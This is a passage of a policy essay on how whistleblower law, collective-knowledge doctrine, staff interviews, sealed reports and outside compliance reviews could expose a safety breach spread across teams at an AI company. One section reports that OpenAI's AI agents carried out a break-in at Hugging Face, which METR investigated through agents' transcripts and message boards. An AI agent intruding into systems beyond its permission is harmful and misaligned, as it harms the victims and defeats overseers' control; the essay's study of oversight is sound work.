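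The tools engineer can fall back on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It protects employees in any job who report a violation of law to the government or inside their company, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it for violations of SB 53. Section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that break no law, but that limit hardly matters when the company has broken a promise in its published framework.

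Both laws require "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation. California's courts have been generous about how much an employee must show. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector of aircraft parts had complained to managers that the company was shipping parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court wrote that an employee in his position did not have to prove an actual violation, and that reasonably based suspicions were enough. The wording of the two laws could also be read more strictly, to require that an employee's own facts add up to a violation, which would exclude nearly everyone in a divided breach.

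Under that approach, the evaluator has a good case. She knows the promise and the date testing ends, and she has a specific reason to think that staff already have the model. The infrastructure engineer who granted the assistant more chips on 11 March has none of this information, and neither do the two teams with mismatched checkpoint forms. They suspect nothing, so even the lowest standard of belief would not help them.

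The evaluator might also report something to a manager who already knows it. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects such a report. The protection helps when managers have tolerated a breach, because an employee who knows only one part cannot tell which managers know the rest.

SB 53 sets a lower standard for anonymous internal reports. Large developers must provide a channel for covered employees who believe "in good faith" that their information indicates a violation. The developer must update the employee every month and share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. But the law's ban on retaliation still requires reasonable cause. An employee with an honest hunch can use the channel, but if colleagues work out who wrote the report, a court may have to decide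 whether the hunch was reasonable.

Reports can also go to separate parts of the government. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The evaluator's report would go to the Attorney General. Either agency may pass an employee's report to other state bodies, but neither has a duty to compare it with the summaries. Even if one did compare them, a summary of risk assessments might not include the date that staff started using checkpoint 41.

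### The European directive

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. This resembles California's standard, but the directive also covers reports of "reasonable suspicions" about actual or potential breaches. According to its introductory recitals, someone can deserve protection for raising a reasonable concern without positive evidence, though not for passing on unsubstantiated rumours.

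The evaluator has reasonable grounds to believe that testing runs until 25 March and that the assistant has improved. She can say she suspects the two are connected without claiming to know which model the assistant uses.

It is less clear whether what she suspects would breach the AI Act. The Act mainly regulates models that companies supply in Europe, and breaking a promise about internal use is not in itself an infringement. If checkpoint 41 belongs to a model already on the European market, the company's duty to keep assessing that model's risks could apply. If it is a new model that nobody outside the company has used, her argument is weaker. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, which might help her, but she would need a court to agree.

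Her protection would also depend on where she works, because the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries. An evaluator in Dublin could rely on it much more safely than one in San Francisco.

The directive's provisions on collecting facts may be its most useful ones for a divided breach. It protects a "facilitator", someone who confidentially helps a colleague to report, so the tools engineer could supply the date of the switch. It also frees people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime.

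American law gives less protection to employees who search for the missing part themselves. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Co.* (1996), a man who believed his employer had denied him a promotion because of his age searched his supervisor's desk, copied confidential papers and showed them to a colleague. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the law against age discrimination did not protect what he did. A court might give more protection to a whistleblower, particularly one who opened only records she was entitled to see. But in a compartmentalized company the missing part is probably in a folder she may not open, and OpenAI gave mishandling sensitive information as its reason for dismissing three safety staff in 2026.

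### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower law yet covers AI safety as such. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, in any job. It would protect them if they told a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company about conduct they reasonably believed was an "AI violation." Employees could not sign these rights away, and anyone who won a retaliation case would get their job back with double back pay.

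The evaluator would have less protection under this bill than under California's narrower law. The bill defines an AI violation as either a violation of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that this excludes violations of state law, including California's rules on safety frameworks. The company's promise therefore doesn't help her. She might argue that the company misled customers, which federal law forbids, but she would first need to know what it had told them. Lawyers approved a statement to customers on 20 March, a week after she noticed the assistant.

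Gitau and colleagues argue that the danger route would require an employee to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, which no comparable statute demands. They want Congress to delete the words about the response. Their argument is even stronger when a breach is spread across teams, because evaluators may know that a model can break into a power company's network, while the safeguards and security teams know what the company has done about it. An evaluator who has heard nothing can't easily tell whether those teams did nothing or just didn't tell her.

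How much this would hurt depends on how judges read "reasonably believes". Courts have split over the same idea under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. In *Day v. Staples* (2009), a federal appeals court required an employee's theory to at least approximate the basic elements of securities fraud. An employee who knows one element out of four would struggle to meet that test. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), brought by two employees who had complained of falsified data in drug trials, the Labor Department's appeals board instead asked what a reasonable person with the same training, experience and knowledge of the facts would have believed. It did not require the employee to establish each element.

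The *Sylvester* test is much better for employees who know only one part, because it depends on whether their belief was reasonable given what they could see. The AI bill would send complaints to the Labor Department first, which gives some reason to hope that this reading would prevail.

The bill also does little for the colleague who supplies the missing fact. It would protect people who assist an official investigation, but Gitau and colleagues note that it does not expressly protect people who help someone else make a disclosure. They would add this protection and also cover outside evaluators, who often work for an organisation that has a contract with the AI company and so may not count as the company's employees or contractors.

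The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Members of Congress have since proposed three broader bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) noted in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that none of the three would override stronger state laws. For now, an American evaluator mostly has to rely on state law.

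### What companies ask for in a report

Companies' own rules tend to require less certainty. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published on 24 March. The new policy protects employees who reasonably believe that an allegation *could* be true. The evaluator would easily meet that standard, because she would need only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

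The policy also lets staff make informal inquiries about possible breaches. The evaluator could ask whether a pilot with 800 users is allowed before testing ends, without accusing anybody. This seems a very good idea, since many people at NASA and General Motors never raised a doubt because it did not feel serious enough for a formal complaint. But it works only if the person who answers finds out which model the assistant is running, rather than just explaining the rule on pilots.

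OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers suspected breaches of law and company policy, and protects employees who report in good faith. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible violation. Anthropic's policy covers fewer subjects. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to separate, unpublished policies. None of these documents protects an employee as securely as a statute would, because each company investigates itself and can rewrite its policy.

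Anthropic also tells staff to leave protected technical details out of their reports. According to AIWI, the company used NAVEX, an outside reporting service, for anonymous reports, so a report containing a training method would itself be a leak. The rule is therefore reasonable, but investigators often need technical details to match one employee's facts with another's.

Suppose the invented company had the same rule, 30 checkpoints in testing and 12 internal tools. If the evaluator reported only that "a model still under evaluation may already be in use", an investigator would have 30 × 12 = 360 combinations of checkpoint and tool to rule out. If the evaluator also named the checkpoint, 12 would remain, and naming the tool as well would leave one. With linked records, the investigator could check all 360 in a few minutes. Without them, the investigator would have to question a dozen teams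 that each use different names for the models.

Leaving out which model was involved does more harm when a second employee comes forward. Suppose the tools engineer separately reports that a manager told him to switch models without the usual paperwork. If neither report identifies the model, the investigator may never realise they concern the same one, and could reasonably close both as unfounded. A checkpoint number would reveal almost nothing to a competitor, but a nervous employee who isn't sure whether it counts as protected will probably leave it out.

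The protected details may be the only evidence that training exceeded a computing threshold. A researcher who believes that three training stages together used more than 10²⁶ FLOP can hardly explain why without giving the figures.

Federal law is less restrictive. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher could therefore give the Attorney General figures that a company with a rule like Anthropic's would want left out of an internal report. This is a strange arrangement if the company wants to hear about its breaches first.

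### How much certainty to require

The argument for a low standard is that a higher one protects hardly anybody who knows only part of a breach. In the earlier example, one weak clue could raise an employee's estimate of the chance of a breach only from 2% to 3%. Even the evaluator's much stronger clue, if such an improvement in the assistant is 20 times as likely when there is a breach as when there isn't, raises the chance to 29% (odds of 0.0204 × 20, or about 0.41).

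A rule that required employees to think a breach more likely than not would protect neither employee. A rule based on reasonable suspicion ought to protect the evaluator. A rule that required only good faith would protect both, as long as they were honest about what they knew. Some laws already require only good faith from people who report a danger. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites Illinois's protection for a "good faith belief" that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger, and a federal law protecting railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith.

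Bullock and Arnold also argue that protection for reporting a danger should not depend on whether the company has broken its own policy, because that condition would discourage companies from adopting strict policies. They are right about reports of danger, but a breach spread across teams often involves no visible danger, so employees also need protection for reporting the broken promise itself. SB 53 provides this protection by making a company's safety framework binding, which gives companies some of the same incentive to promise less.

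The obvious objection to a low standard for reporting is that it would produce false alarms. If everyone reported suspicions that had a 3% chance of being right, investigators would look into about 34 reports for each real breach. At 29%, they would look into three or four. Whether 34 is too many depends on how good the company's records are. If a check means comparing two dates in linked tables, 34 checks might take an afternoon, but if each check takes a fortnight of interviews, they would take more than a year. The practical argument for a high standard is therefore strongest for companies with poor records, which is a reason to give that argument little weight.

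Colleagues may also resent a mistaken accusation, and staff who expect accusations may write less down. An informal question does much less damage, so it makes sense to require less certainty for a question than for a formal allegation.

Leaks are a more serious worry. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and might protect somebody who published details of a dangerous capability. But this is mainly a reason to restrict who may receive a report. According to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the federal bill would protect reports about dangers made to government officials or inside the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. The EU's directive also protects public disclosure, but generally only if official channels have failed, the danger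 is imminent, or reporting to the authorities would be futile or risky.

For a breach divided across teams, the best law seems to be one that sets a low standard of belief and a short list of people who can receive the report. The evaluator who sees that the assistant has improved needs to tell someone who can look up which model it uses, which a journalist can't do.

### When a company knows what its employees know separately

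If a regulator puts the parts together, the company may answer that nobody there knew it was breaking a rule. The best-known American decision on that defence is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987.

Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a single teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. His bank filed no reports at the time. Prosecutors charged the bank with wilfully breaking the law, so they had to show that it knew about the duty to report such withdrawals.

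The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the court fined it $1.24 million.

The appeals court approved the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge and duties into small parts, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those parts, whether or not the employees handling one part know what those handling another are doing. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. Without it, a company could escape liability by dividing up its work, and an open company would be in more legal danger than a secretive one.

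The court needed the doctrine less than its reputation suggests. One teller testified that a head teller had known the withdrawals were reportable and had once decided not to report one because McDonough was a good customer. If the jury believed that, one person had all the necessary knowledge. The court also treated intent separately, allowing the jury to find that the bank had acted wilfully if it had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report. That finding would depend on how the organisation behaved, rather than on adding together innocent states of mind.

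Later courts have mostly refused to combine employees' intent. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in *United States v. LBS Bank* (1990) that employees' knowledge can be combined but specific intent cannot. In securities fraud cases, *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004) directed courts to look at the state of mind of the official who made or approved the false statement. The appeals court in Washington went further in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), which involved a contractor accused of hiding conflicts of interest from the nuclear regulator. It threw out a False Claims Act verdict because the instructions had let jurors combine innocent pieces of knowledge from employees who might never have spoken to each other.

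Those decisions are fair to companies in one respect. Fraud implies that somebody meant to deceive, and combining what three honest employees knew does not show that any of them did. But a director who arranges for nobody to have all the facts may get the same benefit as a company that was only disorganised. Prosecutors could still charge the director personally, or use the arrangement as evidence of intent, but they would have to discover the arrangement first.

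The March breach shows why the wording of the law matters more than the doctrine. SB 53's penalty for failing to comply with a published framework does not depend on anyone's knowledge. If the company promised to finish testing before staff used the model and didn't, the state does not need to add up what six teams knew. This kind of rule suits a breach divided across teams far better than a rule that requires intent, but it also punishes honest mistakes, which is presumably why the maximum penalty is only $1 million.

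The law's ban on false statements works differently. A large developer may not make a materially misleading statement about complying with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The invented company's lawyers relied on an honest answer from product staff when they approved the statement that it tests models before deployment. That statement may even be true, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If the lawyers had written "before anyone uses them", they would still have acted in good faith, but a court would have to decide whether the statement was reasonable for a company whose own logs contradicted it. The court could plausibly follow either line of cases.

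### What directors have to arrange

Directors have a duty even when they do not know about a particular breach. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, and then monitor it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors utterly fail to set up such a system or consciously ignore the warnings they receive through it. These cases are hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith, which is more than carelessness.

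*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Inspectors had found problems in its plants for years and managers knew about them, but the information did not reach the board. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company argued that it had manuals and regular inspections. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because these did not amount to a board-level system for food safety, the most important risk for a company that only made food.

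Two years later, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that managers' reports came irregularly and focused on the business. Employees had raised safety concerns internally, but there was no established way for these to reach the directors. The judge let the main claims against the directors proceed in September 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million that November. Both courts ruled before any trial, and decided only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough.

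Model safety is arguably as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. SB 53 strengthens this argument because the law now requires a company to follow the safety framework it promised to follow. The law also requires large developers to share anonymous reports with their directors, and Boeing's board had no equivalent.

A board's duty is only to have a system, and the standard for having one is low. A board that gets regular briefings and a quarterly count of employees' reports would probably meet it, even if the briefings never compared the date testing ended with the date use began. Directors face more legal risk once they have had a warning. After an incident in which facts stayed in separate teams, as at OpenAI in July 2026, a board that made no effort to find out whether it could happen again would be taking a real legal risk.

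In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas and must report serious warning signs upwards. When a breach is divided across teams, this duty could matter more than the directors' duty, because executives can check the logs themselves.

Employees who own shares can also demand certain company documents if they have a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, a standard that Delaware's Supreme Court has called the lowest possible burden of proof. The evaluator's observation about the assistant might be enough. But amendments in 2025 mostly limited such demands to formal materials such as board minutes, which are unlikely to include the date an internal tool switched to checkpoint 41.

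## Ways to bring the parts together while keeping secrets

The evaluator in the March example was missing one fact, and the tools engineer who had it would probably have told anyone who asked. Opening every record to all staff would let the evaluator look it up, but the risk of theft would be too great. Several methods reveal such facts to only a few people. A company can interview staff about what it has declared, let them file sealed reports that open when they match, hire outside reviewers, or let evaluators work on site.

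### Asking staff whether the company's account is right

Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies in staff interviews could expose a violation of an AI agreement. An AI company could apply the same idea to its own promises. It would first declare what happened in short, dated statements. An interviewer would then take each statement to the person whose work it describes and ask whether it is correct. The interviewer would record which statements staff confirmed, contradicted or could not judge.

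Suppose the invented company makes three declarations:

| Declared statement | Person to ask | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of checkpoint 41 ended on 25 March | Evaluator | Yes |
| The coding assistant switched to checkpoint 41 on 26 March | Tools engineer | No, on 9 March |
| The company released checkpoint 41 | Release engineer | No, checkpoint 42 |

Employees can answer these questions without suspecting anything or accusing a colleague. The tools engineer only has to check when he switched a tool. He knows the model as "assistant-next", so the interviewer should ask for the hash of the file he installed. The release engineer's answer reveals the mismatched forms.

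Keeping employees ignorant makes this method work better. A tools engineer who has never heard of the testing schedule can't report the breach, but he has no reason to lie about the date either. To get a false answer from him, a director would have to tell him the secret or give him a cover story, and then one more person could talk.

The method is much weaker against loyal accomplices. Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Suppose three people could contradict a false statement, but all are accomplices, each with a 90% chance of lying convincingly. The chance that none of them is caught is then 73% (0.9³). If one of the three knows nothing about the breach, that person will probably contradict the statement when interviewed. An interviewer who picked 50 of 1,000 employees at random would have only a 5% chance of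 reaching that person, so interviewers should check each statement with the people who did the work.

The company also has to break its account into statements that one person can judge. No single employee could confirm that a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the company declares the compute for each training stage separately, three team leaders can each check one figure, and the interviewer can add them up. Even then, a data team that counts only the samples it kept will honestly confirm a figure that is too low, unless the interviewer asks what the figure covers.

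Scher's catalogue of checks includes a related one, in which at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. Requiring signatures from several divisions makes sense when knowledge is divided, but all six teams in the March example could have signed "we finish testing a model before staff use it" in good faith. It would be safer to have each team sign a statement of a specific fact, such as the date the assistant switched models.

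A declaration can also leave something out. If the company doesn't mention the coding assistant, the tools engineer has no statement to contradict, so the interviewer should also ask what he worked on that month that isn't on the list. Compute accounting can help find large omitted training runs, but not an omitted tool.

Such interviews have plenty of precedent, but there is little direct evidence about how well they would work at an AI company. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Financial auditors use a similar check when they ask a bank to confirm what a client says it has on deposit. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for more than three years its auditor, EY, did not ask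 a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there, and relied instead on documents from a trustee and Wirecard itself. An interviewer who let managers collect the staff's answers would make the same mistake.

### Sealed reports that open when they match

Some employees suspect something but don't want to be the only one to say so. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that such people leave their information with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. A victim of sexual harassment, for example, could ask the intermediary to forward a complaint only if somebody else complains about the same person. The intermediary would then send both complaints to the authorities, so neither victim would have to go first.

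The method uses a matching rule to group private reports that seem to concern the same thing. This suits weak clues well, because several independent ones together can justify questions that none would justify alone. Sealing the reports also helps keep the clues independent, because people write down what they noticed before they hear what their colleagues noticed.

An escrow only helps if it makes people much more willing to report, because the company never sees a report that has no match. Suppose five employees each have a clue and a 10% chance of making an ordinary report. The chance that the company hears from at least one of them is 41%. If each instead has a 40% chance of leaving a sealed report, and two reports are enough to open them, the chance of a match is 66%. But if each has only a 20% chance, the chance of a match falls to 26%, and the company would do better without the escrow.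 Some people who would have spoken up at once may also leave a sealed report instead and feel they have done their duty.

A bigger difficulty is that the parts of a divided breach don't resemble each other. Two harassment complaints can be matched because they name the same person. If the evaluator reported a suspiciously good coding assistant and the tools engineer reported skipped paperwork for "assistant-next", a program that matches only identical names would leave both reports sealed.

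A looser rule could match reports that concern the same commitment in the same month. If staff left 60 unrelated reports in a year, spread evenly at random over the 120 combinations of 10 commitments and 12 months, about 15 pairs would match by chance. Requiring reports to also share one of 30 checkpoints would cut this to about one false pair every two years. But the evaluator's report would then no longer match the tools engineer's, because the engineer doesn't know his model's checkpoint number. The intermediary could solve this with the company's list of model names, which the company may not want to hand over.

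A person could read all the sealed reports and look for connections that a computer would miss, though the reports would then be less secret. Psst, a nonprofit co-founded by Amber Scorah, works roughly like this. Technology workers can leave information in its encrypted online safe, and its lawyers can look for others with similar concerns.

The best-known matching system is Callisto, which began on American campuses in 2015 and lets survivors of sexual assault find out whether someone else has named the same perpetrator. Its usage figures don't show how many users would have come forward without it. They are also weak evidence of how well matching would work for breaches at AI companies, where there may be no perpetrator to name. An escrow like Callisto can't help with the two checkpoint forms, because nobody would think to leave a report.

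Other services advise insiders without receiving any secrets. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, runs one called Third Opinion, where employees can anonymously ask questions worded to leave out confidential details. AIWI then finds independent experts to answer them. The evaluator could ask whether companies usually count a pilot with several hundred internal users as deployment. She would learn from a good answer whether her worry is worth pursuing, but not which model the coding assistant runs. Because her question leaves out the details, the service would also struggle to connect it with one from the tools engineer.

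### Outside compliance reviews

Outside reviewers can check for a breach before anyone suspects one. Homewood and colleagues describe reviews in which an independent party checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough.

Much of the outside scrutiny published so far concerns the company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. This criticism is useful, and Anthropic had opened itself to it, but a reviewer can judge a company's argument without learning whether staff used a model too early.

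Homewood and colleagues sort what a compliance reviewer could ask for into four kinds of information. In the March example, the date that matters is in the last of them:

| Kind of information | Examples | What it would probably show about March |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published policies, organisation charts | What the company promised and which teams were involved |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | The fourteen-day or three-week test plan and the rule that testing comes first |
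| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | How a checkpoint passes from one team to the next |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | That "assistant-next" was checkpoint 41 from 9 March |

The proposed review has three levels, and only the most comprehensive includes technical information. The middle level adds staff interviews, which could still catch the March breach if the interviewers asked the tools engineer for a date. General questions about how the teams work together would probably get accurate but useless answers.

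One way to assess compliance is to turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. For the promise about testing, the control could be that no use listed in the use table began before testing of that checkpoint ended. After applying this check to the five tables described earlier, the reviewer could publish that two of the three uses needed explaining, without revealing what any of the models can do.

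The company still has to show the reviewer more than the public sees, which creates a risk of theft. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count covers all kinds of third parties, so it shows that the danger is real but not how often reviewers are to blame. Homewood and colleagues suggest precautions such as secure reading rooms, a log of every file a reviewer opens, and splitting up the reviewers' duties.

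Dividing the review among several people can recreate the original problem. If one reviewer may see only the evaluation dates and another only the computing logs, neither can tell that staff used a model too early. METR also restricts what its own staff can see, using six confidentiality levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, which they refer to by code names. This is a sensible way to protect a client's secrets, but at least one reviewer needs to see all the parts of a given promise.

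Employees may also withhold information from reviewers. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the practical obstacles to a review, but they also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. Both seem plausible, even for the same person, who might speak freely in private but say nothing in front of a manager. When a breach is divided across teams, someone who knows that a fact is damaging may leave it out, but the tools engineer has no reason to censor a date that means nothing to him. A nervous employee might still answer only the exact question asked and never mention the pilot with 800 users.

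Self-censorship can also affect records, because staff who know that an outsider will read their messages may raise doubts in person instead, leaving nothing for a reviewer to find.

The other weakness is timing. Both of the more demanding options that Homewood and colleagues describe involve a review every 12 months, so the reviewer might not find the March breach until almost a year later, provided the logs still exist. They also mention reviews triggered by events. A sensible trigger would be a large change in who is using an unreleased model, such as the one the security team approved on 12 March.

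### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can do when a company lets them in, and how much depends on the terms of their access. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research colleague contracted to METR visited OpenAI from 29 to 31 July 2026, and again on 5–6 and 15–16 August.

On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also received a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Each return visit substantially changed their understanding, which is a good reason not to rely on a single visit.

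They tested whether the data was complete by taking 100 random messages and looking for the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A compliance reviewer could do the same with 100 random entries from the security team's access log, looking for each one in the use table. If the table left out one entry in 20, all 100 would match only 0.6% of the time. If it left out one in 1,000, the reviewer would miss the gap about 90% of the time, so sampling is a poor way to find one small tool.

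The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. And they had so much material that they left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that took a while to catch.

The scope was a bigger limit for anyone interested in divided knowledge. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added, and nearly all concerned the agents. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope left out its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators therefore had an unusually detailed view of the agents' messages to each other, but they were not there to examine communication between OpenAI's teams.

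OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much of the argument they are missing.

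METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to do the analysis. To their credit, the investigators disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating over redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an evaluator with no financial stake can still have a reason to soften a report.

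### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators' role would include checking that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). On 12 September, Sam Altman called such access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would provide it too.

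Independent experts soon asked for details. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could sue if a company broke one.

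These are two different promises. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor to read a report once a year, while employee-like access seems to mean a desk, a laptop and a login. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the second. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says that outsiders who see only the final version of a model cannot detect problems that arise while staff are using earlier ones. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the answer, but the March example supports its argument, because the breach was over by the time the product team had a final version to share.

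Anthropic was the first to provide this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving it to a METR team. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

The team's first assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the threshold that no single team could apply. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of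 the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that outsiders saw the facts together, but they must largely trust METR's interpretation. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

The amount of redaction varies a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important beyond what it notes. Deeper access may turn up more information that a company has good reason to hide.

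Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges is right about authority, because Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Scher similarly notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But METR's ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic, since it had already published the critical review of Anthropic's Risk Report in May.

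"Employee-like" access may also be too narrow, because most employees don't have access across teams. A METR evaluator with only the access of the invented company's evaluation team would have known that testing ran until 25 March but nothing about "assistant-next". She would need access across teams to see the whole breach.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after its president signed the accord. Koch and co-authors Alex Turner and Amber Scorah are all critics of how AI companies treat insiders. The dismissals matter here because Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

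OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on handling information. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI cited an internal investigation and described the conduct as "breaking the trust essential to our work". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said each of them had violated policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

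The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and each has a separate explanation:

- **Korbak** was working on an investigation without precedent, while OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies. He later wrote that OpenAI had told him only verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.
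- **Balesni** was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** still had access to an executive's e-mail, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

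Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it may have fair reasons not to discuss former employees in detail. METR, which presumably knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR. The three accounts also differ enough that OpenAI could be right about one and wrong about another.

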